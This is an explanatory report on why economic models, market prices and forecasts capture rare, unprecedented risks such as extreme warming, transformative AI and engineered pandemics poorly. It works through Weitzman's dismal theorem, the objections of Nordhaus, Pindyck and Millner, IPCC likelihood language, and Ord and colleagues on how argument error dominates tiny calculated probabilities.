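# Why economic models and market forecasts capture rare, unprecedented risks poorly: climate tail risk, transformative AI and biorisk

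## The problem and the concepts needed to follow it

Governments, firms and insurers judge future losses mainly by building economic models, reading market prices and asking people for forecasts. These methods work well on things that happen often. An insurer knows how many houses burned each year, and a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Economists and forecasters now apply the same methods to events that have never happened and could be ruinous. The main cases are warming far beyond the expected range, transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) and biorisk (the risk of catastrophe from natural, accidentally released or deliberately engineered pathogens). This report examines the claim that methods fitted to ordinary variation are weakest on events outside it.

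The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that experience is always useful, but that an analyst can learn little from it about extremes outside its range and so has to rely on largely subjective prior assumptions.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made a broader complaint about his profession in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Economists study recessions, wars, floods and financial crises, in which output falls and later recovers. Their tools suit small changes, priced risks and outcomes within a familiar range. Human extinction has none of these features, and Leigh thinks that is why economists have mostly left it to philosophers. The lecture doesn't count what economists work on. Its reference list, much of it from the past decade,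 includes a fair number of economic papers on catastrophe, so "neglect" here has to mean that the literature is small.

### Two risks with the same average

Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose one risk carries a 50% chance each year of losing 1 unit, and another a 0.5% chance of losing 100 units. Both have an expected loss of 0.5 units a year, so someone who cared only about expected loss would pay the same to eliminate either.

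An analyst with twenty years of records will see about ten losses from the frequent risk and estimate an average loss near 0.5 a year. For the rare risk, the chance of twenty years without any loss is 0.995 to the power 20, or about 90%, and her estimate is then zero. In the other 10% of cases she sees at least one loss of 100 and estimates 5 a year or more, at least ten times the true average. No twenty-year record of the rare risk can give her the right answer, because the only possible estimates are 0, 5, 10 and so on.

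More data help, but slowly. The yearly variance is 0.25 for the frequent risk and 49.75 for the rare one, so she needs 199 times as many years of data to estimate the rare risk's average loss equally well. She would need about 600 loss-free years to reject a yearly chance of 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level, and she would have to assume that the chance had stayed the same throughout, which nobody would assume of a new technology. If the loss would leave nobody to keep records, no available record will include one.

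Leigh warns that when past data are scarce, the estimated risk may be lower than the true risk. In this example, the estimate is too low nine times in ten. In the remaining case it is far too high, because a short record that happens to contain a disaster overstates the risk.

### Improbable, unprecedented, unrecoverable

The jurist Richard Posner, whom Weitzman quotes, defined a catastrophe as an event that people believe to be very improbable and that would cause harm so great and sudden that it would seem discontinuous with everything before it. An event can have some of these properties without the others.

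An improbable event has a low probability, but it may have happened many times before. Any one lottery ticket is unlikely to win the jackpot, yet thousands of jackpots have been won and anyone can work out the odds. An unprecedented event has no past instance from which to count a frequency, but it may be quite probable. In 2019, the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air was higher than at any time in at least 2 million years, according to *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021), an overview of physical climate science from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. No human society had lived with such a concentration before, yet anyone who followed emissions could have predicted it. An unrecoverable loss is one that permanently prevents a return to the earlier path. Extinction would be such a loss,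 whereas the Black Death killed around one European in three and Europe recovered.

Extreme climate change has a low or poorly known probability. It has a partial precedent. Allan and colleagues report that roughly 3 million years ago, the planet was 2.5°C to 4°C warmer than in 1850–1900 and seas were 5 to 25 metres higher than today. The precedent is only partial because there were no cities or farms then. Some of the physical damage, such as sea-level rise, would last for centuries to millennia. It is harder to know whether human societies could recover.

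Transformative AI is unprecedented, unless one counts the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which were events of a different kind. People disagree about whether it is improbable, and many researchers think it is not. Its arrival is also distinct from any catastrophe it might cause. Only some outcomes, including human extinction, would be unrecoverable. The Australian Treasury lecture cites estimates of the probability of catastrophe that range from zero to well above 10%.

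Biorisk falls into both categories. Natural pandemics have a long record, and humanity has recovered from all of them. An engineered pandemic that could cause human extinction would be unprecedented, and people who worry about one generally do so because the loss would be so large, not because they think it is likely.

### Uncertainty and the shape of the tail

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty, where no data exist from which to specify the probabilities. A house fire is a risk in Knight's sense because an insurer can set a premium from its yearly chance, which is about 1 in 300 by Leigh's figure. An engineered pandemic is closer to Knightian uncertainty because the tools change every few years, the intentions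 of possible attackers are hard to observe, and some ways for things to go wrong may not have occurred to anyone yet.

A related idea is structural uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model itself. A gambler who knows that a die is fair and has six faces is uncertain only about what he will roll. If he doesn't know how many faces it has, he is structurally uncertain, and he can't rule out higher numbers just because a handful of rolls all came up below seven.

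Some statisticians reject Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty because anyone can name the odds at which they would bet, and those odds are a probability. They are right about this, and such probabilities make calculation possible when there are no past cases to count. But for an event with no record, two sensible people can name odds that differ by a factor of a thousand, and no data will arrive in time to bring them to agreement.

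The disagreement matters most in the tail, the part of a distribution far from the expected outcome. "Tail risk" here means the chance of an outcome in the bad tail. A tail is thin if the probability of exceeding some size falls at least exponentially as the size grows, and fat if it falls more slowly. Weitzman counts the normal distribution (the bell curve) and any distribution with fixed upper and lower limits as thin-tailed. The standard fat-tailed example is the power law, in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to x raised to a negative power.

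The table compares a normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 0.182/x³ for x above about 0.57. The constant 0.182 gives both distributions the same chance of exceeding 2.

| Size of loss, x | Chance of exceeding it, normal | Chance of exceeding it, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 148 |
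| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 352 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 687 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ (roughly) | 1 in 5,500 |

The choice of curve hardly matters for losses of 1 or 2. At 5, the power law gives a probability about 5,000 times higher than the normal distribution does, and at 10 the probability under the normal distribution is effectively zero. Under the power law, doubling the loss divides its probability by eight, however large the loss is.

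An analyst with a hundred observations would struggle to choose between the normal distribution and the power law. About 87% of hundred-observation records from the normal distribution contain nothing above 3, but so do about 51% of those from the power law. A record with nothing above 3 therefore favours the normal distribution by less than two to one, while the probabilities the two distributions give for the losses she worries about differ by a factor of thousands.

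### Putting a value on a bad outcome

Expected loss weights every unit equally, but losing a unit hurts people more when they have less. For someone who owns 101, losing 100 is much more than a hundred times as bad as losing 1, because the last units pay for food and shelter. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each further unit of consumption adds less to wellbeing than the one before. They therefore use expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome to people by its probability and adds up the results.

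Economists often model utility as the logarithm of a person's wealth. The rare risk from the earlier example then reduces expected utility about 1.4 times as much as the frequent risk for someone who owns 200 units, and about 4.6 times as much for someone who owns 101. Someone who owns exactly 100 could lose everything, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the expected utility calculation is no longer usable. Weitzman's theorem concerns what happens to cost-benefit analysis when a fat tail includes losses that leave people with almost nothing.

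When a loss could end the future, time has to enter as well. Leigh writes social welfare as

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, u is the utility from that consumption, ρ is the discount rate, E is the expectation over possible futures, and S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession or a war lowers c_t for some years, but extinction sets S_t to zero permanently, so every later term disappears.

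The value of those later terms depends heavily on ρ. Discounting means giving a later benefit less weight than the same benefit now. There are good reasons to discount money, since savings earn a return and an extra unit will do less for later people if they are richer. Neither reason applies easily to lives. At 5% a year, one life now would outweigh about 39 billion lives five hundred years from now, and at 1% it would outweigh about 145. Leigh accepts rates of 3 to 5% for comparing streams of income but thinks few people would accept what a 5% rate implies about lives.

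Economists compare money with deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If each of a thousand people would pay $10,000 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. It is not the price at which any of them would agree to die. The figure comes from small risks to individuals, and an economist who multiplies it by the world's population to value extinction is applying it far beyond the choices it was based on. Weitzman's model depends on a quantity of this kind, and he could say little about its size except that it is presumably very big.

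### Likelihood and confidence

A probability alone gives no hint of how good the evidence behind it is. The IPCC keeps the two things on separate scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out for its authors. Likelihood is the stated probability of an outcome:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
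| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | at most 1% |

The bands overlap, so a virtually certain outcome is also a likely one. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. The bottom row is coarse for tail risks because one chance in 200 and one in a billion both count as exceptionally unlikely, although a ruinous loss might justify great expense at the first probability and none at the second. Under the guidance, a full distribution or a numerical range is preferable when authors have the information for it.

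Confidence is how well evidence and expert agreement support a finding. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and grade agreement as low, medium or high. They use both grades to assign one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. The level is not a probability, so "low confidence" in an outcome does not mean the outcome is unlikely.

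A likelihood normally requires high or very high confidence, and authors who have less should state their confidence level alongside it. Where they understand a process poorly, they may give no probability at all. The worst outcomes often have the least evidence, so they are the most likely to go without a number. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognized this problem. They asked authors to report on the tails, in words if they could not give figures, and warned that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty.

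Sea level rise is an example. Under a very high emissions scenario, Allan and colleagues give a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, relative to 1995–2014, with medium confidence. They add that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", but with low confidence and without assigning a probability, because scientists do not understand well enough how ice sheets behave. The IPCC calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", a label that covers probabilities that are low *or not well known*. 10 New Insights in Climate Science stresses that these probabilities have not necessarily been shown to be low. Readers who take the label literally will therefore be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

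Others have complained that authors applied the system inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear, as Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both*. The 2021 assessment is still the latest on the physical science. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the next assessment's first draft to run until 2 October 2026.

### What a model, a price and a forecast take in

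An economic model needs equations and parameters. The modeller estimates some parameters, such as the effect of hot years on harvests, from past data and chooses others, such as the discount rate. Beyond the range of the data, the result depends on the shape of the equation she picked.

Market prices come from trades, and traders care about what they will receive and when. A danger therefore moves a price only if it changes someone's payoff or plans. No one can collect on a bet that humanity will end, but traders who expected the end might save less and spend more now, and enough of them would move interest rates. Leigh thinks markets underprice species-ending risks partly because people not yet born do not trade.

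A forecast includes a person's judgement. The forecaster may start from how often similar things have happened, reason about causes, or look at what other forecasters think. Forecasters improve by finding out that they were wrong, which they can do for elections and next quarter's inflation. Most of today's forecasters will not live to see a forecast about extinction by 2100 scored, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it.

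## Theory: when a small chance of ruin dominates a cost-benefit calculation

To include an unlikely disaster in a cost-benefit analysis, an economist multiplies its harm by its probability and adds the product to the total. This works if the products shrink as the outcomes get worse, because she can then ignore outcomes beyond some point. Weitzman's dismal theorem describes how the products can grow instead when an extra unit of consumption becomes much more valuable as people get poorer and the spread of possible outcomes has to be estimated from limited evidence.

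### From a bell curve to an infinite price

The model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C in the future, after subtracting any damage from climate change. Y is the natural logarithm of C, so Y = 0 means people consume as much as today and Y = −2.3 means they consume a tenth as much.

The value of one extra unit to someone who consumes C is C^(−η), which equals exp(−ηY), where η is relative risk aversion and Y = ln C. At η = 2, which Weitzman uses in his examples, halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.

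In Weitzman's model, people would give up β·E[exp(−ηY)] units of consumption today to provide one certain extra unit in the future, where β is the weight on future utility. Setting β = 1 counts future utility fully and keeps the arithmetic simple.

Suppose first that Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s. Then

E[exp(−ηY)] = exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

which is finite whatever the numbers are. With μ = 0, s = 0.5 and η = 2 it is exp(0.5), or 1.65, so people would give up 1.65 units now for a certain unit later. Terrible outcomes are possible, but under a normal distribution their probability falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises.

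Now suppose that nobody knows s. The analyst has n observations of Y, each of which Weitzman interprets loosely as the finding of one scientific or economic study. Before seeing them she gives each possible s a weight proportional to s^(−k), where k stands for the strength of her prior knowledge. She updates these weights on the observations by Bayes' rule and averages over every s that remains possible. The result is no longer a normal distribution but a Student-t, which looks similar in the middle and has fatter tails:

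f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/(nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

Here v is the variance of the observations. Far from the mean, this density falls like |y| to the power −(n+k). The value of an extra unit, exp(−ηY), grows exponentially as Y becomes more negative. This growth eventually outpaces the density's power-law decline, so the expectation is infinite.

Averaging over s directly may make this easier to see. With μ = 0 and η = 2, the price of a certain future unit is exp(2s²), which is about 7 if s is 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ if s is 5. If the analyst has ten observations with a variance of 0.25, and k = 1, she considers an s near 5 about 15 million times less likely than an s near 1, but the price is 7 × 10²⁰ times higher.

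More data help but never remove the problem. With a hundred observations the density falls extremely fast, like |y|^(−101), but this is still a power of |y|. The extra observations only mean that the products start to grow at a larger |y|. The price settles at its correct finite value if she keeps collecting data while holding fixed the worst outcome she will consider, but with any fixed amount of data it rises without limit as she considers worse and worse outcomes.

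Weitzman's argument also works for many distributions other than the normal. It relies on a result by Michael Schwarz, who showed in 1999 that an unknown scale parameter produces a power-law tail for a very broad class of starting distributions. The argument also works for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

### A floor under consumption

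Weitzman didn't believe that anyone would pay an infinite price. He made the price finite by assuming a floor D, below which people die, and he tied D to a quantity λ that resembles the value of a statistical life. λ is the rate at which people would trade consumption against a small probability of catastrophe, measured in multiples of present consumption. The floor is then

D = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

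At η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of present consumption. Weitzman put the value of an ordinary statistical life at very roughly a hundred times consumption per head, which gives a floor of about 1%. In the dismal theorem, however, λ has to represent the value of civilization, or of life on Earth. If λ is 1,000, the floor falls to about 0.1%. Weitzman defended the method only as better than the alternatives.

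The calculation depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured. At η = 2, people would give up a share pλ/(1 + pλ) of their consumption to remove a probability p of catastrophe. In Weitzman's example, λ = 1,000 and p = 0.5%, so the share is 83%. With λ = 100 and the same probability, it is 33%. Most economists would regard either as an extraordinary amount to spend on one danger.

### Moving the cut-off

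The table continues the example above, with η = 2, μ = 0, a standard deviation of 0.5 in the data and k = 1. It shows the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption when the analyst treats any consumption below a given floor as if it were at the floor.

| Floor, as a share of today's consumption | Spread known (normal) | Spread estimated from 10 observations | Spread estimated from 4 observations |
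|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.65 | 1.96 | 2.84 |
| 1/100 | 1.65 | 2.07 | 9.6 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 120 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.65 | 2.65 | 3,300 |
| 1/100,000 | 1.65 | 7.2 | 130,000 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.65 | 74 | 6 million |

If the spread is known, the floor makes no difference. With four observations, lowering the floor from 1/100 to 1/1,000 (raising λ from about 100 to about 1,000) multiplies the price by more than twelve. By comparison, discounting future utility at 1% a year for two centuries divides every entry by 7.4. This is what Weitzman meant when he claimed that uncertainty about the tail can matter more than the discount rate, which climate economists had debated for years.

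In the column for ten observations, lowering the floor from 1/10 to 1/1,000 raises the price by only 11%, and an analyst who stopped there would reasonably think it had settled. The price rises sharply only at levels of consumption too low for anyone to live on. Weitzman elsewhere takes $50,000 as average American income, and one ten-thousandth of that is $5 a year. The theorem still holds with ten observations, but it has little practical importance unless λ is in the tens of thousands or more. Weitzman says a conventional analysis is adequate when n + k is large relative to λ, meaning that the analyst knows a lot compared with how much could be lost.

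Nobody can count n, the number of independent observations, for a real risk. Climate studies share data and methods, so 22 studies provide fewer than 22 independent observations, and none has data on what happens to consumption in a much hotter world.

Computer simulations can miss the problem. Modellers often use Monte Carlo simulation, running a model thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs and averaging the results. In the four-observation case with a floor of 1/1,000, about 95% of the price comes from outcomes below 1/100 of today's consumption. Their combined probability is about 1 in 2,600, so a simulation with a thousand runs would include none of them about two-thirds of the time. Weitzman recommended that modellers oversample the worst scenarios for this reason.

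### The 2009 figures for warming

Weitzman thought climate change met the theorem's conditions. He made a rough estimate of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, by averaging the upper tails of 22 studies that the IPCC had cited in 2007. He got about a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

Weitzman then added the carbon that warming itself might release from permafrost and other soils. Warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 1.2°C/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks, so a small increase in g has a large effect when g is near 1. Adding 0.067 to g, an estimate based on Antarctic ice cores, raised 7°C to about 11.5°C and 10°C to about 22.6°C. He rounded these down and assumed a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, over roughly two centuries and with only gradual efforts to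 cut emissions.

He called them "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates" and said they were not based on hard science. Later work on climate sensitivity has replaced the studies behind them. He also argued that his conclusion did not depend on these figures, because the difficulty of estimating such numbers was itself the problem.

### Whether the tail is fat enough

William Nordhaus of Yale, who developed DICE, the best-known integrated assessment model, accepted the theorem's mathematics but doubted that its conditions often hold. He called the conditions limited in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and gave several reasons in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010).

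One problem with the warming figures is that if two studies use different data, averaging their 95th percentiles doesn't give the 95th percentile of what they jointly imply. Suppose one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand. Together they are about as precise as the larger study alone, but averaging their percentiles makes the joint estimate look more than fifteen times as uncertain as it is.

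Nordhaus is right about this, and the error makes the tail too fat. He also objected that the extra feedbacks had no empirical foundation, which is too harsh given the ice-core estimate. His objection that Weitzman hadn't considered how long the feedbacks would take is fair.

Nordhaus also questioned how the model represents learning. In the model, knowledge about the spread comes from a sample and a prior that favours no particular scale, whereas scientists know about climate sensitivity largely from physics, which may limit its possible values. He proposed an upper limit based on the Vostok ice core from Antarctica, which shows that temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over the last 400,000 years. Since each drives the other, a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide overstates the effect of carbon dioxide, so its result can serve as an upper bound. He got nearly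 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide and suggested ruling out anything above about 12°C.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed this debate and agreed that the choice of prior is hard to defend. He noted that another standard method would give an exponential prior for s, which he argued would produce a thin tail. In the normal case, though, an exponential prior would not make the price finite, because exp(η²s²/2) grows faster than the prior falls. The prior would have to fall about as fast as a bell curve or exclude large values of s. Weitzman replied to such proposals that a restrictive enough prior does make the price finite, but that the price then depends on the prior.

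Millner added a physical argument against very fat tails in temperature. A more sensitive climate takes longer to warm fully, and the delay grows roughly as the square of the sensitivity. In a simple model with this property, warming by any given date has an upper limit even if sensitivity has none.

An upper limit on temperature does not by itself limit harm. Weitzman pointed out in 2009 that nobody knows how very high temperatures would affect welfare. Millner notes that the usual damage functions leave people with some consumption at any finite temperature, even one at which human blood would boil. If consumption instead falls to zero at a temperature the planet has any chance of reaching, the calculation again gives an infinite result.

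Nordhaus's most direct evidence comes from economic history. If the chance that consumption falls below a share c of its earlier level is proportional to c^a, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite as long as η is below a. This distribution has a fat tail for consumption but only an exponential tail for its logarithm, which is much thinner than the tail of Weitzman's Student-t.

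To estimate the exponent a, Nordhaus examined output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. He found that a was between 3.7 and 4.5 for these disasters as a whole and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. Taking 3 as a representative value, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the price to be infinite. Under the condition above, an η of 3 would be enough, but that is still higher than the value of 2 in Weitzman's examples.

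This is reasonable evidence about national disasters but weaker evidence about global ones, because a collapsing country can receive food, loans and refugees' remittances from places that are not collapsing. The sample also contains few extreme falls. The exponent estimated from them has a standard error of 0.75, which Nordhaus says is an underestimate because the periods overlap, so the data cannot exclude an exponent below 2.

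### Whether ruin is infinitely bad

If the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, a society should be willing to make enormous sacrifices to avoid even a negligible chance of reaching zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. The standard utility function with η above 1 implies that the world should pay even if the probability of impact is 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

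This objection no longer applies once the floor is in place. If λ = 1,000 and the probability is 10⁻¹⁰, people would give up about one ten-millionth of their consumption, far less than $10 trillion. But this calculation requires a value for λ, so the objection rules out an infinite price, but the amount people would pay still depends on λ.

Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, also rejected unlimited marginal utility and concluded that a thin-tailed risk can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one once the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of cutting consumption to a fifth of today's level, and another has a 0.1% chance of cutting it to a thousandth. At η = 2, an extra unit is worth 25 times today's value in the first disaster and a million times in the second. Multiplied by their probabilities,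 these values come to 2.5 and 1,000. If the value of an extra unit is capped at 100 times today's, they come to 2.5 and 0.1, and the first danger matters more.

A substantial chance of serious but limited damage may therefore be enough to justify strict climate policy, even without a fat tail. But Pindyck's conclusion depends on the limit, risk aversion and the damage function. In the example, the ranking reverses if the limit is above 2,500.

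Millner thinks the utility function is the theorem's real weakness. He considers one in which relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption falls to zero, so that utility and marginal utility stay finite. A parameter ν controls how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to someone with nothing. With η = 4 and a very fat-tailed distribution, the price varies by a factor of about 100 million as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but changes little once ν is above 1. He suggests that values of ν above 1 might therefore be a good choice.

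The drawback of this stability is that, at ν = 1, an extra unit of consumption is worth only 2.4 times as much to a person who has nothing as to a person with today's average consumption. Few people who have thought about hunger would accept that ratio. At ν = 0.001 it is about 4 billion, which may be too high. Expected utility theory does not determine where the right ratio lies between these two values.

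Millner also cites a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky showing that if utility is bounded, sufficiently unlikely events do not affect the choice between policies. This rules out paying any price to avoid even the smallest chance of ruin. But how unlikely an event must be before it can be ignored depends on the bound, and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe was far from negligible in Weitzman's example.

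Millner also points out that bounded utility for every individual doesn't guarantee a bounded total. If people's aversion to risk varies without an upper limit, a tiny, extremely cautious minority can make the average loss infinite. Whether anyone's preferences should count for that much is an ethical question.

The model also ignores deaths. It evaluates a world with almost no consumption by the average utility of the people living in it, but such a world would have few people or none. Millner prefers to multiply the number of people by the amount by which their average utility exceeds a fixed "critical level". As the population approaches zero, so does its contribution to the total, unless utility falls even faster. Extinction then counts as the loss of everything good that would have followed, as in Leigh's formula, rather than as minus infinity. That loss may still be immense, depending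 on how many people would have lived and how much their lives count today, which the dismal theorem doesn't address.

### From a price to a policy

The theorem gives the value of one small, certain addition to future consumption, not the total amount to spend. Several economists raised this objection, including Nordhaus, who pointed out that the model contains no policy.

If people can store consumption safely, the first sliver they set aside is infinitely valuable, but later ones are not. Once they have stored an amount a, future consumption cannot fall below a, so the value of a further unit cannot exceed a^(−η). Millner proves that the best amount to store lies strictly between nothing and everything. In a simple example by the economist Larry Karp, the best amount is about as sensitive to the rate at which people discount future utility as to the probability of catastrophe.

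Millner's answer is that climate policy offers no such safe store. Cutting emissions makes disasters less likely without guaranteeing anyone a minimum. He therefore lets spending change the probabilities instead. Suppose the probability density of a large temperature rise T falls like T^(−g), and consumption falls like T^(−γ). Expected utility is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

Millner cites a version of DICE in which γ = 2, and a simple theoretical model of climate feedbacks gives g = 2. With these values, η has to be below 1.5. At η = 2, any policy that leaves g at 2 has an infinitely bad expected outcome, so the problem affects the choice of policy as well as the value of a single unit. However, g = 2 describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and Millner's argument about delays gives a reason to doubt that it holds at any particular date. His calculation shows that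 the objection fails in general, but not that real climate policies have infinitely bad expected outcomes.

Some dangers also have no remedy. Nordhaus notes that if no policy could prevent the worst asteroid impacts, their probability would not matter to the choice of policy, however bad they were.

### What survives without the infinity

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, largely gave up defending the infinite result. "Infinity is a side show," he wrote, and the real issue was that cost-benefit results are not robust. He illustrated this with a normal and a power-law distribution for climate sensitivity, both with a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of exceeding 10°C is 1.4% under the power law and about 7 in 10 million under the normal distribution, so the choice between them may lead to very different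 policies.

Weitzman also tried to estimate what people would pay to avoid such an outcome, using an ordinary value of a statistical life of $10 million, or two hundred years of average American income. If 10°C of warming meant the death of humanity and had a 1-in-20 chance of happening, each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid it. He listed reasons why this estimate could be much too high or much too low, and offered it mainly to show how hard it is to find a reliable upper limit.

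Weitzman's case for stricter policy no longer depended on the infinity. He argued that a policymaker who finds a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally credible should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because the losses from wrongly rejecting it would be much larger. Similarly, a homeowner who hears equally credible advice for and against fire insurance would lean towards buying it. The argument is sound when both models have real support. Without that condition, it would favour whichever model predicted the worst disaster, and someone could always invent a model that predicted a worse one. Weitzman recognized that the argument also applies to remedies, since buried carbon dioxide might escape and attempts to cool the planet artificially might go badly wrong.

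Waiting for better information is a serious option when people can reverse a mistake quickly, but Weitzman thought they could not do this with carbon dioxide. He cites estimates that if its concentration peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 after a century and 500 after a thousand years, compared with 280 before industrialization.

Nordhaus ended up closer to Weitzman than their dispute suggests. He found no convincing case in which the tail makes the answer infinite, but he agreed that tails can be extremely important. He also proposed a useful test. Suppose officials decide how far from a fault line people may build by considering earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. They can repeat the calculation with cut-offs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. They can stop once the safe distance levels off, but if it keeps growing, the result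 depends on the cut-off they chose.

The table above shows that a result can appear to settle and then change again, which limits this test. An analyst therefore has to extend the test at least as far as the worst outcome she considers possible, and repeat it with other distributions and other values for ruin. If the recommended policy stays the same, the dismal theorem is no obstacle to acting on it. If it changes, reporting a single cost-benefit figure would hide the assumption behind that figure.

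This reasoning applies beyond climate. Weitzman's list of comparable dangers included pandemics, biotechnology and "runaway computer systems", though he considered climate change more worrying than any of them. He was less concerned about asteroids because astronomers know their orbits and how often large ones have struck, so n, the number of observations, is large. It is far smaller for an engineered pandemic or a catastrophe caused by AI.

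## Theory: why a very small calculated probability depends on the argument behind it

Weitzman's analyst is uncertain about the spread of her distribution but not about her equations or arithmetic. Real analysts may get the physics wrong, leave something out of the model or confuse two units. The possibility of such mistakes hardly matters if an analyst calculates a probability of 10%, but it can matter more than anything else if she calculates one in a billion.

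Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) express this as a formula in *Probing the Improbable*. Their test case was the particle colliders that a few critics feared might destroy the Earth, but the formula applies to any calculated probability.

### A calculation and the chance that it is wrong

Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

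P(X) = P(X|A) · P(A) + P(X|¬A) · P(¬A)

P(X|A), the figure that scientists publish, is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(¬A), which equals 1 − P(A), is the probability that it is flawed. P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose scientists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. Their argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total is

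P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the published figure. The second term makes up 99.9% of it. The scientists could refine their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, or even zero, and the total would still be about one in a million.

The calculation is still valuable. A reader who would have put the probability at one in a thousand without it can now lower her estimate a thousandfold, though not a millionfold, as the published figure would imply.

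For larger probabilities, the correction is negligible. If the scientists had calculated 10%, with the same chance of a flaw, the total would lie between 9.99% and 10.09%, whatever the value of P(X|¬A).

### Errors that a range of parameters misses

Scientists often allow for uncertainty by varying a model's parameters, the numbers they feed into it. An astronomer estimating the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth can try many values for its position, speed and mass. This deals with parameter uncertainty, but every run uses the same equations, so varying the values won't correct an error in the equations themselves, such as leaving out the pull of another planet.

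Ord and colleagues therefore separate three sources of error. The theory may be inadequate, the model may omit something important even though the theory is adequate, or the calculation may contain a slip. A sound argument has to avoid all of them, so

P(A) = P(T) · P(M|T) · P(C)

where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate and C that the calculation is correct. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the whole argument has a chance of about three in a thousand.

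Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a poor model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had ignored the contribution of lithium-7. Their range covered only the reactions they had thought of. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

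Weitzman's two distributions for climate sensitivity show how much model error can matter. The power law gives a 1.4% chance of a sensitivity above 10°C. A scientist who is 99% sure of the normal distribution, and would otherwise accept the power law, should put the chance at about 1 in 7,000 (1% of 1.4%), which is two hundred times the chance under the normal distribution alone.

### How often arguments fail

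To estimate P(¬A), Ord and colleagues first looked at retraction rates. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical analysis suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For calculation errors, they used hospital data, which show that staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Risk analysts have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues guessed one mistake per thousand simple calculations. They also cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

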